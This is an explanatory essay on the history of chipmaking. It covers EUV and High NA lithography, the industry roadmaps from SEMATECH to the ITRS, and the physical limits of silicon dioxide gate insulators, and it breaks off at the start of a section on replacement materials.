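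The light source caused most of the delay. ASML's German partner Zeiss solved the problem of the mirrors fairly early, though ASML had expected them to be the hardest part. Each mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent is left after ten reflections, and the source has to be very bright. It fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, hitting each one twice. The tin turns into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off EUV light. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, the source in its 2010 machine delivered one watt. Printing 125 wafers an hour took 250 watts.

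ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research and development over 17 years. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to contribute to the research and bought shares in ASML. In 2013, ASML acquired Cymer, the American firm developing the light source. The full cost was higher, since chipmakers also did their own development work and the US government had funded early research at its national laboratories.

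While EUV was delayed, chipmakers kept using immersion lithography and multiple masks. Optical lithography lasted longer than predicted partly because its replacement wasn't ready. If EUV had worked in 2006, the forecasts of the 1990s would have seemed off by a decade or less.

Whether the forecasts came true depends on the meaning of "optical". Levinson (2003) defined optical lithography as using light, a mask that the light passes through, and optics that can shrink the image. He said no solution was apparent for wavelengths below 157 nanometres, and that assessment has held up well. EUV masks reflect light, so by his definition EUV is not optical and optical lithography did reach a limit. EUV began to replace optical lithography for the finest layers in 2019, but optical lithography still prints the other layers of the same chips.

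### High-aperture machines in 2025 and 2026

ASML's newest machines keep the 13.5-nanometre light and raise the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which reduces the half-pitch from 13 to 8 nanometres. As in earlier machines, a larger aperture also reduces the depth of focus. With k₂ at 0.5, the depth of focus was nearly 8 micrometres for the machines of the late 1970s. It is about 62 nanometres at an aperture of 0.33 and 22 nanometres at 0.55.

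In 2022 ASML planned to ship the first of these "High NA" machines at the end of 2023 and expected volume production in 2025. Intel had one installed in 2024. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 says customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High NA machines by the end of that year. In July 2026 ASML announced that Intel was using them in high-volume production of some of its Panther Lake processors. High NA is therefore about a year behind the 2022 plan, a small delay compared with that of the first generation of EUV.

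The announcement, *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), covers only certain layers, which Intel has qualified for machines with and without High NA. The yields match, so Intel could print the same processors without High NA. The production run is therefore good evidence that the High NA machines work, but it does little to show that anyone needs them yet. According to ASML (2026), Intel had processed over a million wafers on High NA by September 2026, including wafers used for testing and research.

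Other chipmakers are at an earlier stage. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, counts ten machines running at four customers, with three more on the way. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, reports that the machines were available for use 84 percent of the time in July and that ASML was aiming for 90 percent in the fourth quarter. Under ASML's plan, customers first use High NA for research, then test it on one or two layers, and finally design chips that rely on it for the most critical layers. Bits&Chips (2026), in *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase*, estimated that chipmakers were two to three years from using High NA in high-volume production. Intel's processors came sooner, but they seem closer to the second stage of ASML's plan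 than the third.

The main argument against High NA is its price. Each machine costs around $400 million, according to Quartz (2026), about twice as much as an ordinary EUV machine. Moore recalled paying about $12,000 for a lithography machine in 1968. Tom's Hardware's *Intel has championed High-NA EUV chipmaking tools* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a High NA exposure costs 2.5 times as much as an ordinary EUV exposure. It also reports IBM simulations in which one High NA exposure saves money if it replaces three or four ordinary ones. The two estimates are compatible, because at 2.5 times the cost, a High NA exposure is more expensive than two ordinary exposures but cheaper than three, at least if other costs are equal. Adoption therefore depends on how soon chipmakers need patterns so fine that they would take three or more ordinary exposures.

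High NA machines print only half the usual area in one exposure with today's six-inch masks. A larger chip requires joining two exposures, which Intel calls stitching. Intel and ASML are promoting 6-by-12-inch masks to remove this restriction. ASML is aiming for 2033 for the larger masks and expects them to raise productivity by 40 percent, according to TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026).

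## Industry roadmaps as shared targets

Printing finer lines is useful only if the other equipment and materials for making chips are ready too. The 157-nanometre project was short of masks and protective films as well as lenses, and every new process node risks similar shortages. Each node needs new equipment for adding, etching and polishing materials, purer chemicals, better ways of finding defects, and often new packages and design software. Separate companies make most of these things, and each has to start work years before the first chips go on sale. If one item is late, the others can't be put to use until it is ready.

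Small risks of delay add up quickly. Suppose a node needs 30 new items, each with a 95 percent chance of being ready on time. If the chances are independent, the chance that all 30 will be ready on time is only 21 percent (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). If each item has a 99 percent chance, it rises to 74 percent.

From 1992 the chip industry tackled this problem with roadmaps, shared documents stating what each part of chipmaking had to achieve and by when. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law*, a blog post, calls the international version a "social innovation" that set the pace for a widely dispersed industry. Some people go further and call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, which came true because companies planned around it. The roadmaps probably helped, but the trend began long before them, chipmakers often beat or ignored the published dates, and density kept rising after the main roadmap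 ended.

### From SEMATECH to the international roadmap

The American roadmaps grew out of fear of Japanese competition. In the late 1970s the Japanese government and Japanese electronics companies ran joint research projects on chip manufacturing, and Japanese firms then took much of the memory market from American ones. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, warned that the decline of American chipmakers might threaten national security. The government agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"), a $200-million-a-year research consortium. Only American companies could join. According to Flamm, SEMATECH turned away the Japanese chipmaker NEC in 1988, even though NEC had a factory in the United States.

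SEMATECH's planners began with workshops on about 30 topics, from lithography to robotics. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) gives an insiders' account of them, as Spencer later ran SEMATECH and Seidel led one of the roadmap's working groups. The lithography workshop listed X-rays as an option for printing lines of 0.35 micrometres, and the industry did not decide to use ordinary mercury lamps for those lines until 1994. The planners had more success with polishing. They realized that chips with more than two layers of metal wiring would need flatter surfaces, and SEMATECH made chemical-mechanical polishing a priority.

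In April 1991 a federal advisory committee brought together nearly 100 specialists to consider whether American companies could make chips with 0.12-micrometre features by 2000, about one generation ahead of schedule. The specialists thought they could, but people in the industry questioned whether moving that fast would be worth the cost. The committee was due to close, so it asked the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body, to continue the work. Gordon Moore, then Intel's chairman and head of the SIA's technology committee, chaired a three-day workshop in Texas in November 1992, where about 200 people from companies, universities and government drew up the first full roadmap.

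The SIA called the next edition, in 1994, the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS). After another edition in 1997, it invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to take part, because American companies no longer led in every technology that a new node required. The resulting International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) began with an update in 1998, and full editions followed every second year from 1999. The last was the 2015 edition, which came out in 2016. The broader International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) replaced the ITRS.

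Rivals who agree on the pace of innovation could easily attract antitrust scrutiny. A 1984 American law gave registered research consortia limited protection, which Flamm thinks was important in making the roadmaps possible. The title page of the Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2003) carries a notice that the document is for "technology assessment only" and disregards commercial considerations about individual products.

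### How an edition was made

Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* uses the published editions to reconstruct how the roadmaps were written. A coordinating group first drew up a table of overall targets, such as the size of the smallest feature, the number of bits on a memory chip and the supply voltage. Working groups of specialists then worked out what these targets required in their own areas. The 1994 edition had eight groups, including ones for lithography, wiring, packaging and factory design. They circulated drafts, checked their requirements against one another's and defended the results at an open meeting.

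The 1994 roadmap's overall targets assumed that the number of components on a chip would keep quadrupling every three years until 2010. Spencer and Seidel report that many experts doubted this but couldn't agree on how much growth would slow, so the organizers kept the old rate. The roadmap's most important assumption was therefore an extrapolation of the past trend.

The roadmap also covered costs. In 1992 the organizers wanted the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon to fall from $4.00 to $3.50 over 15 years. They allotted 35 percent of that cost to lithography, 25 percent to etching and metal layers, 20 percent to cleaning, 15 percent to furnaces and implanting, and 5 percent to measurement. A toolmaker could therefore see what its machines had to do and roughly how expensive they could be.

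Producing the American roadmap cost about $1 million a year, very little compared with SEMATECH's budget. The international version, the ITRS, involved many more people. Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, who worked on its design and testing, reported 839 contributors to one edition.

Each edition looked 15 years ahead, or five generations at the old pace. Companies were supposed to develop the nearest two generations themselves. The next two needed feasibility studies, which companies, universities and government would pay for together. Many requirements for the fifth had no known solution, and most of the research would fall to universities and public laboratories. *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (McLellan, 2017) describes a talk in which Paolo Gargini, who chaired the ITRS and directed technology strategy at Intel, defended the long horizon. Gargini said that money can buy more people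 and equipment, "but you can't buy more time". Academic and laboratory research takes about ten years, and getting the result into mass production takes several more.

The working groups coloured the cells of their tables to show how ready the industry was:

- White cells marked requirements that manufacturers could already meet and were refining.
- Yellow cells marked those with a known solution that was not yet in production.
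- Red cells marked those with no known solution that a factory could use.

A solid block of red became known as the "red brick wall". In slides on the roadmap, Kahng (2002) alternatively defines a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars of research and development.

A red cell was in effect a dated forecast that progress would stop, published so that someone would prevent it. If the forecast failed, the forecasters may still have been right about the obstacle and may have helped remove it. This makes it harder to judge forecasts of the end of Moore's law by counting how many came true.

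Kyu follows one requirement, the area of a DRAM cell. In the 2001 edition, the first red entry was for 2013, 12 years ahead. Engineers had found a solution by 2007, and Kyu considers the obstacle cleared by 2013. The table shows the cell area that successive editions gave for 2013.

| Edition | DRAM cell area for 2013 (square nanometres) |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 4,100 |
| 2003 | 6,100 |
| 2005 | 6,100 |
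| 2007 | 6,100 |
| 2009 | 3,840 |
| 2011 | 3,140 |
| 2013 | 4,700 |

If the 2013 edition is right about its own year, the 2001 edition's figure for 2013 was only 13 percent too small, while the 2011 edition's was a third too small. The accuracy of the 2001 figure looks partly lucky, since the next three editions moved away from it. The planners relaxed the target when engineers struggled and tightened it after a breakthrough, so the roadmap and the engineers influenced each other. Spencer and Seidel concede that roadmaps are out of date as soon as they are written.

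### How a forecast becomes a target

The roadmap had no budget or implementation plan, and nobody had to meet its dates. It could still influence what companies did by changing what they expected of one another.

Suppose a chipmaker and a toolmaker must each choose whether to be ready for the next node in two years or in three. Production starts only when both are ready. An early start is worth 10 to each firm and a late start is worth 6. Getting ready costs a firm 5 if it hurries and 2 if it doesn't. A firm that hurries alone still gets a late start, so its profit is 1. The table lists the chipmaker's profit first.

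| | Toolmaker takes two years | Toolmaker takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| **Chipmaker takes two years** | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Chipmaker takes three years** | 4, 1 | 4, 4 |

If both firms hurry, neither gains by slowing down alone. If both take three years, neither gains by hurrying alone. Either pace can therefore last, and which one the firms settle on depends on their expectations. Let *p* be the chipmaker's estimate of the chance that the toolmaker will hurry. Hurrying pays if

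5p + 1 × (1 − p) > 4

which means that *p* must be more than 0.75. A chipmaker that depends on 30 independent toolmakers would have to be just over 99 percent sure of each. A timetable that everyone has helped to write, and that everyone knows the others are reading, can provide some of that confidence. If it provides enough, the firms hurry and the timetable comes true.

With the same numbers, no shared date can make hurrying worthwhile if it costs more than 6, because a firm is left with less than 4 even when everyone else is on time. If nobody knows how to do the job, the cost is effectively infinite. EUV, for example, arrived six years after the date in the 2003 roadmap. Similarly, the 2001 edition projected that clock speeds would double about every three years until 2010, according to Kahng's slides, but they stalled in the mid-2000s.

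Flamm argues that until the 1980s Moore's law worked as an informal version of the roadmap. Chipmakers kept to the expected schedule because they believed their competitors would, though a slower one might have been more profitable for all of them. Suppose two rivals earn 4 each if both take three years to develop the next generation of chips, and 3 each if both take two, because faster research costs more. If only one hurries, it earns 5 and the other earns 1. Each earns more by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and earn 3 instead of 4.

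A roadmap can therefore help a chipmaker and its suppliers speed up, but it can't easily make rivals slow down. The 1999 roadmap projected a return to a longer interval between nodes, but chipmakers ignored it and introduced the 130-nanometre node in 2001, two years after the 180-nanometre node. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, reports repeated calls to slow down for the sake of profits, none of which had worked by then.

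### The move to two-year nodes

The best evidence that coordination mattered is a change of pace in the 1990s. New nodes had been arriving about every three years. In 1992 SEMATECH, under Spencer, set out to cut the interval to two years, and nodes began arriving faster a few years later.

But the two-year goal was SEMATECH's, and the 1994 roadmap still had three-year intervals. The table compares the dates in that roadmap, as Spencer and Seidel give them, with Kyu's dates for Intel's processors. The comparison is rough, because the roadmap's dates were for the first shipments of DRAM and companies had begun to name nodes loosely.

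| Feature size in the 1994 roadmap | Roadmap date | Intel processors | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 µm | 1995 | March 1995 | 0 |
| 0.25 µm | 1998 | January 1998 | 0 |
| 0.18 µm | 2001 | October 1999 | 2 |
| 0.13 µm | 2004 | July 2001 | 3 |
| 0.10 µm | 2007 | May 2004 (90 nm) | 3 |
| 0.07 µm | 2010 | January 2006 (65 nm) | 4 |

Intel went through four generations in the eight years from January 1998, or one every two years. Flamm puts the start of the faster pace one node earlier, because the industry introduced the 0.25-micrometre node a year ahead of the 1994 roadmap. The planners adopted a two-year interval only after that, in the 1997 edition, for the step to 0.18 micrometres.

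These dates are hard to reconcile with a simple self-fulfilling prophecy. If companies had just followed the published plan, nodes would have kept arriving every three years. The roadmap may have set a minimum pace, assuring each firm that the others would be ready by a certain date while leaving it free to try to finish sooner. SEMATECH's separate goal may also have persuaded suppliers that a faster cycle was coming. Flamm raises this possibility but thinks it may be impossible to tell how much the coordination contributed. Competition from fast-growing Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers also gave everyone a reason to hurry.

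In McLellan's account of Gargini's talk, SEMATECH's members worried about helping their competitors, and people saw the consortium as a way to get government money for work the companies had planned anyway. Gargini is not neutral, since he had steered Intel towards a rival research centre, imec in Belgium. Flamm is not a complete outsider either, since he helped shape the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies as a US official. Still, Gargini's complaint suggests that SEMATECH's budget overstates what it added.

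### What the price evidence adds

Flamm also uses prices to measure the effect of faster nodes. A typical new generation of DRAM put four times as many components on a chip 1.4 times as large, so if silicon costs the same per unit of area, each component costs 1.4/4, or 0.35 times, as much as before. Spreading that fall over three years or two gives

three-year nodes: 1 − 0.35^(1/3) = 30 percent a year

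two-year nodes: 1 − 0.35^(1/2) = 41 percent a year

Actual prices changed much more abruptly. DRAM prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 8 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 53 percent a year from 1995 to 1999. The annual decline for microprocessors went from 40 to 62 percent. The faster introduction of new nodes can't explain changes this large, and Flamm attributes a substantial part of them to temporary causes such as swings in demand and stronger competition.

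Flamm's 2009 figures for simpler products suggest that something other than new nodes was pushing down prices across the industry. Diodes and power transistors depend much less on the finest lines, but their prices also started falling after 1995. Between 1991 and 1995, diode prices rose by about 4 percent a year and power transistor prices barely changed. Over the next four years, both fell by 9 to 10 percent a year.

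Averaging over 1991 to 1999 smooths out some of these swings. DRAM prices fell by an average of 34.5 percent a year. Four years at Flamm's 30 percent followed by four at 41 percent would give about 35 percent. The close match must be partly luck, but it suggests that Flamm is right about how much the faster nodes sped up the fall in prices. It doesn't explain why the nodes came faster, so it is weak evidence that the roadmaps were responsible.

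### The pace before the roadmaps

The number of components on a chip had been growing exponentially for more than 30 years when the SIA held its first workshop. DRAM capacity had been quadrupling about every three years since the early 1970s, and the 1992 planners took their targets from such trends. The roadmaps can't have started the growth. At most they helped to sustain it once chipmaking had become too complex for informal coordination. Their stated purpose was to sustain it. The foreword to the 1994 edition, which Kyu quotes, warns that the American industry might not keep up its historical rate without a common vision and more cooperation.

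Moore's law itself might have coordinated the industry before then. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) argues that Moore designed the law as a management tool to drive innovation at Fairchild and Intel, sell their chips and beat other companies. In this account, Intel could keep up the pace only if its suppliers did too, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and later set up the roadmaps.

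Moore, however, said in 2005 that he didn't think anybody had been planning their business around his 1975 forecast. Both accounts could be true if the law became a planning tool only gradually. But if Moore was right about 1975, expectations based on his forecasts can't explain the growth before then.

Competition can also keep up a pace without a shared document, as it did with the 64-kilobit DRAM around 1980. American companies had led the 16-kilobit generation. For the 64-kilobit chip, most of them tried to get ahead by introducing new designs and processes that they would also need for the 256-kilobit chip, and almost all of them ran into unexpected problems. Japanese companies instead improved and enlarged their 16-kilobit designs, and reached the market almost two years earlier. Of the American companies, only Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up, by redesigning their chips quickly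 and at great expense. By 1983 Japanese companies had three quarters of the world market for DRAM.

Ten years earlier, such delays at the American companies would probably have held back the whole generation, because no one else could have made enough chips. Japanese competition meant that the 64-kilobit chip arrived roughly when people expected it. Companies also had different ideas about how to make it, so one mistake was less likely to stop them all. The roadmaps, by contrast, tended to steer companies toward the same approach. Gargini argued that the industry has room for only one winning technology, because chipmakers, toolmakers and materials suppliers all have to agree on it.

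The 64-kilobit chip is a single generation, and nobody can know how long the American companies would have taken without Japanese rivals. This example also doesn't rule out a role for expectations. The Japanese companies were aiming for a fourfold increase in capacity because everyone in the memory business knew that was the next step. But fear of losing the market would have been a strong reason to hurry even if nobody had heard of Moore's law.

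### Why the roadmap ended

The cost of a leading-edge factory has doubled about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law. According to Kyu, it had reached $14 billion by 2015. Fewer and fewer companies could afford one. In 2017 McLellan counted only four still building leading-edge factories for chips other than memory: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. SEMATECH alone had started with 13 corporate members, all American.

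A public roadmap is most useful when many chipmakers need to tell many suppliers what to prepare for. When only a few chipmakers are left, they can settle dates directly with their suppliers and keep those dates from competitors. Intel, Samsung and TSMC had already done something similar when they invested in ASML in 2012. This consolidation among chipmakers is probably the main reason the public roadmap lost importance. Intel may also have had less reason to support it. Lécuyer thinks skilful management of the roadmaps helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s, about when the ITRS ended.

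The industry's goals had also become more varied. From 2005 the ITRS distinguished between "More Moore" (continued scaling) and "More than Moore" (adding functions, such as radios and sensors, that don't necessarily improve with smaller transistors). A single table of feature sizes was no longer a good summary of what customers wanted.

*The chips are down for Moore's law*, published in *Nature* in February 2016, reported that the industry would soon abandon its pursuit of Moore's law. According to *MIT Technology Review*, the last ITRS edition projected that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021.

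Transistor density kept rising after the ITRS ended in 2016, so the trend didn't depend on a public roadmap, at least by then. The roadmap may still have been necessary in the 1990s, when there were many more companies to coordinate. A chipmaker planning a new node still has to know when its lithography machines, masks and resists will be ready, but it now works out more of those dates in private.

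## Gate insulators: the limit calculated in 1972 and the warning of 1999

One group of red cells in the roadmaps marked a problem that physicists had identified decades earlier. The gate insulator, the thin layer between a transistor's gate and its channel, was silicon dioxide for about 40 years. Smaller transistors need a thinner layer, but current leaks through a layer only a few atoms thick. In 1972 two researchers calculated how small transistors could get before leakage and related problems prevented further shrinking. In 1999 the industry's planners expected to run out of known solutions by 2005.

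Chipmakers stopped thinning the silicon dioxide insulator in 2003, at about a quarter of the minimum thickness calculated in 1972. Transistors kept shrinking anyway, and in 2007 Intel replaced the silicon dioxide with a different material.

### The smallest transistor that could work

In *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics*, which appeared in print in 1972, Hoeneisen and Mead (1971) calculated the size of the smallest MOS transistor that would still work. They concluded that punch-through and the breakdown of the gate insulator set the minimum. Mead is the Caltech professor who named Moore's law.

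Punch-through happens when the channel is too short. The two contacts at its ends, the source and the drain, are regions of silicon with one type of added impurity, or dopant, and the channel has the opposite type. Where the two types meet, a depletion region forms, which contains almost no mobile charge. The depletion region around the drain widens as the drain voltage rises. If it reaches the one around the source, current flows regardless of the gate, and the transistor can't switch off. The width of a depletion region is

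width = √(2εV / qN)

where ε is the permittivity of silicon, *V* the voltage across the region, *q* the charge of an electron and *N* the number of dopant atoms per unit of volume in the channel. Suppose the drain is at 2 volts, the junctions add about 0.9 volts of their own, and the channel has 10¹⁷ dopant atoms per cubic centimetre. The two regions are then 0.19 and 0.11 micrometres wide, so the channel has to be longer than 0.30 micrometres. Quadrupling the dopants halves this to 0.15.

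Extra dopants also make the transistor harder to turn on, because the gate has to balance their charge before it can draw mobile charge into the channel. With the quadrupled dopants, this takes about 5 volts across 50 nanometres of silicon dioxide, but only half a volt across 5 nanometres. A short channel therefore needs a thin insulator. If the voltages stay the same, the shortest possible channel is proportional to the insulator's thickness.

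Silicon dioxide breaks down permanently when the electric field in it reaches roughly 1 volt per nanometre, so the voltage across the insulator limits how thin it can be. A chip that runs at a lower voltage can have a thinner insulator, but only until tunnelling becomes a problem. Electrons behave partly like waves, and the wave extends a little way into the insulator. If the insulator is thin enough, the wave reaches the far side, and an electron can appear there even though it lacks the energy to cross. Hoeneisen and Mead took about 5 nanometres as the minimum thickness for this reason.

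Hoeneisen and Mead calculated that the shortest channel was 0.24 micrometres long in their 2-volt example and about 0.15 at the extreme. They said the smallest possible channel was a tenth as long as the shortest of the time, and thought electron beams were accurate enough to make it. A chip could then have 10 to 100 million transistors per square centimetre, provided its circuits were fully dynamic, meaning they hold information as stored charge and draw almost no steady current. At the growth rate of the time, the industry would reach the limit within a decade. Hoeneisen and Mead said their limits applied only to flat (planar) devices made of silicon and silicon dioxide, as engineers then knew them.

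### How the numbers compare with later chips

Most of the later figures in the table come from *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), in which four Intel engineers describe how the company replaced the insulator.

| Quantity | Limit calculated in 1972 | Later chips |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness of silicon dioxide | About 5 nm | 1.2 nm (2003) |
| Channel length | 0.24 µm at 2 volts, about 0.15 µm at the extreme | Gate length of 0.035 µm (2007) |
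| Transistors per square centimetre | 10 to 100 million | About 1.7 billion in the memory cells of a test chip (2006) |
| When chips would reach the limit | By about 1982 | Late 1990s, for channel length |

The predicted date was wrong because growth slowed. Meindl, in *Ultra Large Scale Integration and Beyond*, puts the most complex chips of 1972–73 at about 11,000 components. Doubling every year would have taken that number past 10 million in just under ten years, so "within a decade" was a reasonable extrapolation. But the "cleverness" that Moore described in 1975 was running out. By 1981 the most complex chips had about 600,000 components, and in 1982 the finest features in commercial production were still about 2 micrometres across.

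Extrapolating feature size would have worked better. By Meindl's figures, it fell by about 11 percent a year, or tenfold in 20 years. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988), from Bell Labs, used a rate of 13 percent and expected features of 0.1 micrometres around 2000. Intel's processors had smaller features than that by 2004, so the forecast was only a few years off.

The 1972 calculation related channel length to insulator thickness fairly accurately. In *MOS Scaling* (1998), Thompson, Packan and Bohr compared Intel's manufacturing processes of the previous two decades and found that the channel was about 45 times as long as the insulator was thick. At that ratio, a 5-nanometre insulator gives a channel of 0.225 micrometres, close to the lengths calculated in 1972, and a 1.2-nanometre insulator gives one of 0.054 micrometres. Most of the error in the calculated channel length therefore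 came from the assumed minimum thickness.

The density estimate failed for the same reason. At 100 million transistors per square centimetre, each transistor takes up a square 1 micrometre on a side, nearly seven times the 0.15-micrometre channel length. Intel's 2006 test chip fitted six transistors into little more than a third of a square micrometre, so each took up a square about 0.24 micrometres on a side, also about seven times the gate length. Relative to channel length, Intel packed its transistors no more tightly than the 1972 estimate allowed. Nvidia's Rubin has some 21 billion transistors per square centimetre, about 200 times the top of that estimate.

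Engineers also found ways to reduce punch-through. In *Physical and Technological Limits in Size of Semiconductor Devices* (1975), Sugano accepted the 5-nanometre minimum but noted that a lightly doped drain avoids punch-through, because part of the depletion region then spreads into the drain instead of the channel. Later processes placed the channel's dopants more carefully. In simulations by Thompson and colleagues, a 0.15-micrometre channel with most of its dopants below the surface leaked no more than a 0.18-micrometre channel with evenly spread dopants.

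Physicists of the 1970s disagreed about which limit mattered most. Hoeneisen and Mead considered random variation in the number of dopant atoms and judged it less severe than breakdown. Sugano, drawing on a 1974 paper by J. T. Wallmark, called it the most serious limit. The number of dopant atoms in a small region varies by about its square root. With an average of 1,000 atoms and a tolerance of 10 percent, about two regions in a thousand fall outside the tolerance, which would spoil 20,000 transistors on a chip with 10 million. With an average of only 100 atoms, about a third of the regions fall outside. Channels eventually shrank until they held roughly 100 dopant atoms, and the chips still worked because designers had learned to accept much more variation than 10 percent.

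### Why silicon dioxide could get thinner

Estimates of the gate insulator's minimum thickness kept falling. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, citing work that Meindl published in 1995, assumed 3 nanometres and arrived at a minimum channel length of about 100 nanometres. In 1998 Thompson and colleagues put the minimum thickness at 1.6 nanometres. *The Relentless March of the MOSFET Gate Oxide Thickness to Zero* (2000), from Bell Labs, suggested 1.3 nanometres, when the layers in production chips were 3 to 5 nanometres thick. Those layers stopped getting thinner at 1.2 nanometres, or about five atoms.

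The insulating material was the same throughout. Nobody had found a way to stop electrons from tunnelling through it, and engineers were accepting more leakage. As a rule of thumb, the tunnelling current rises tenfold for every 0.2 nanometres by which the insulator is thinned. A chip with a 1.6-nanometre insulator therefore leaks over a billion times as much current through each unit of gate area as one with a 5-nanometre insulator, but this can still be a small current because so little leaks through 5 nanometres.

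Thompson and colleagues set their limit at the point where a switched-off transistor leaks as much current through its gate as between its source and drain. At the time, that was about 1 nanoampere per micrometre of transistor width. A chip with 50 million transistors, each 1 micrometre wide, would leak 0.05 amperes, which at 1 volt wastes only 0.05 watts. A hundred times as much leakage would waste 5 watts, which would be a nuisance in a laptop but would not stop the chip from working.

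The same leakage would ruin a dynamic circuit. Charge stored on a gate would drain away in about two millionths of a second at Thompson and colleagues' limit, but dynamic memories of the 1970s had to hold their charge for thousandths of a second. Hoeneisen and Mead based their density estimate on fully dynamic chips, which may partly explain why they wanted a thicker insulator.

The 1998 limit also depended on how much transistors leaked when switched off, and that was increasing. According to Bohr and colleagues, each new generation leaked about three times as much between source and drain as the one before, or about 27 times as much over the three generations from 0.25 micrometres to 90 nanometres. If leakage through the gate could rise by the same factor, the rule of thumb would allow the insulator to be another 0.3 nanometres thinner, lowering the limit to 1.3 nanometres. Thompson and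 colleagues therefore applied a good test, but they held the transistors' leakage fixed while the industry was allowing it to grow.

Engineers also worried that thin layers would wear out. Earlier projections had put the minimum thickness for a reliable layer at 2.2 to 2.6 nanometres, but *Gate Oxide Reliability Projection to the Sub-2nm Regime* (2000), also from Bell Labs, found 1.6 nanometres reliable enough. The study took account of soft breakdown, in which a layer starts to leak at one spot without failing completely. Uniform thickness also helped. According to Solid State Technology, IBM researchers found that ignoring variations of just 0.1 nanometres in layers about 2.6 nanometres thick could throw off a projected failure rate by a factor of 100.

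### The red brick wall

By the late 1990s the industry had forecast when silicon dioxide would no longer work as a gate insulator. Thompson and colleagues predicted that conventional MOS transistors would reach their limits in 2002, with the 0.13-micrometre generation. The 1999 roadmap was slightly more optimistic and placed its "red brick wall" beyond the 100-nanometre node, which the planners expected to reach in 2005.

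The gate was one of the central problems in the wall. In *1999 ITRS*, Burggraaf (2000) quotes Gargini, who saw "no limitations" for the next five years and "formidable obstacles" after that. The industry would have to replace two materials that dated from the 1960s: the silicon dioxide and the polysilicon (silicon consisting of many small crystals) of the gate above it. Gargini still expected chip designers to hardly notice the change. Walter Class, who led the working group responsible for the gate, thought there was a "high probability" that a new insulator and two new metals would be needed at the 100-nanometre node.

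In the 2001 edition, the Semiconductor Industry Association and its partners warned that the industry could reach the wall as early as 2003. The date was this early because new nodes were arriving faster than the planners had expected, not because the obstacle had become harder. They had brought the 100-nanometre node forward by two years.

According to the 2001 edition, a red cell could mean either that the industry would eventually reach the value, perhaps late, or that it never would, because progress had stopped or a workaround had made the value irrelevant. Silicon dioxide turned out to need a workaround.

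The warning was accurate about silicon dioxide itself, which chipmakers stopped thinning in 2003, at the 90-nanometre node. But the layer still worked at that node, so they did not need a replacement as soon as Class thought. The 1999 roadmap called for an insulator equivalent to 1.0 to 1.5 nanometres of silicon dioxide at the 100-nanometre node, and plain silicon dioxide at 1.2 nanometres met that target.

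Intel then kept the thickness the same for the 65-nanometre node while shrinking the rest of the transistor. It gained speed in other ways, such as straining the silicon crystal in the channel, which helps charge move through it. But shrinking the gate did get harder. Under the 2001 roadmap, gates were to shrink to 37 nanometres in 2004 and 25 nanometres in 2007, but Intel's processors of late 2007 had 35-nanometre gates, which put gate length about three years behind schedule.

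The wall also threatened transistor density less than its name suggested. Bohr and colleagues write that Intel could have shrunk its transistors for the 45-nanometre node without a new insulator, but the smaller transistors would have worked little better than the old ones and used more power. The number of transistors per chip could therefore have kept rising for at least one more generation, but buyers would have had less reason to pay for the extra transistors.

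### A thicker layer with the same effect

The gate and the channel act as the two plates of a capacitor. The capacitance determines how much charge a given gate voltage draws into the channel:

capacitance per unit area = kε₀ / thickness

Here ε₀ is a constant of nature and *k*, the dielectric constant, describes how strongly the insulator responds to an electric field. Thinning the layer raises the capacitance, but so does a material with a higher *k*. Engineers compare materials by the thickness of silicon dioxide that would give the same capacitance:

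equivalent thickness = actual thickness × (k of silicon dioxide / k of the material)

Silicon dioxide has a *k* of about 4. Intel kept its recipe secret, but Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* cites an estimate that the new insulator was a form of hafnium oxide with a *k* six to eight times higher. If its *k* is six times higher, a 6-nanometre layer has the same effect on the channel as 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide, but electrons have to tunnel six times as far.

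Real layers lose some of this advantage. Many candidate materials need a film of silicon dioxide underneath, because they don't form a clean boundary with silicon. If this film is 0.5 nanometres thick, with 3 nanometres of the new material on top, the equivalent thickness is 3/6 + 0.5, or 1 nanometre, and the film accounts for half of it. Electrons also cross a nanometre of hafnium oxide more easily than a nanometre of silicon dioxide. Intel's new gate reduced leakage by a factor of more than 10, far less than expected from the extra thickness alone.

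A metal gate also helps. The charge on either side of the insulator sits slightly away from its surface, and Thompson and colleagues calculated that this adds about 0.7 nanometres to the effective thickness. About 0.3 nanometres of that comes from the channel, and most of the rest comes from a depleted layer inside the polysilicon gate. A metal gate has no such layer, so it saves up to 0.4 nanometres, which is a large gain when the whole insulator is equivalent to about 1 nanometre.

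### The search for a replacement

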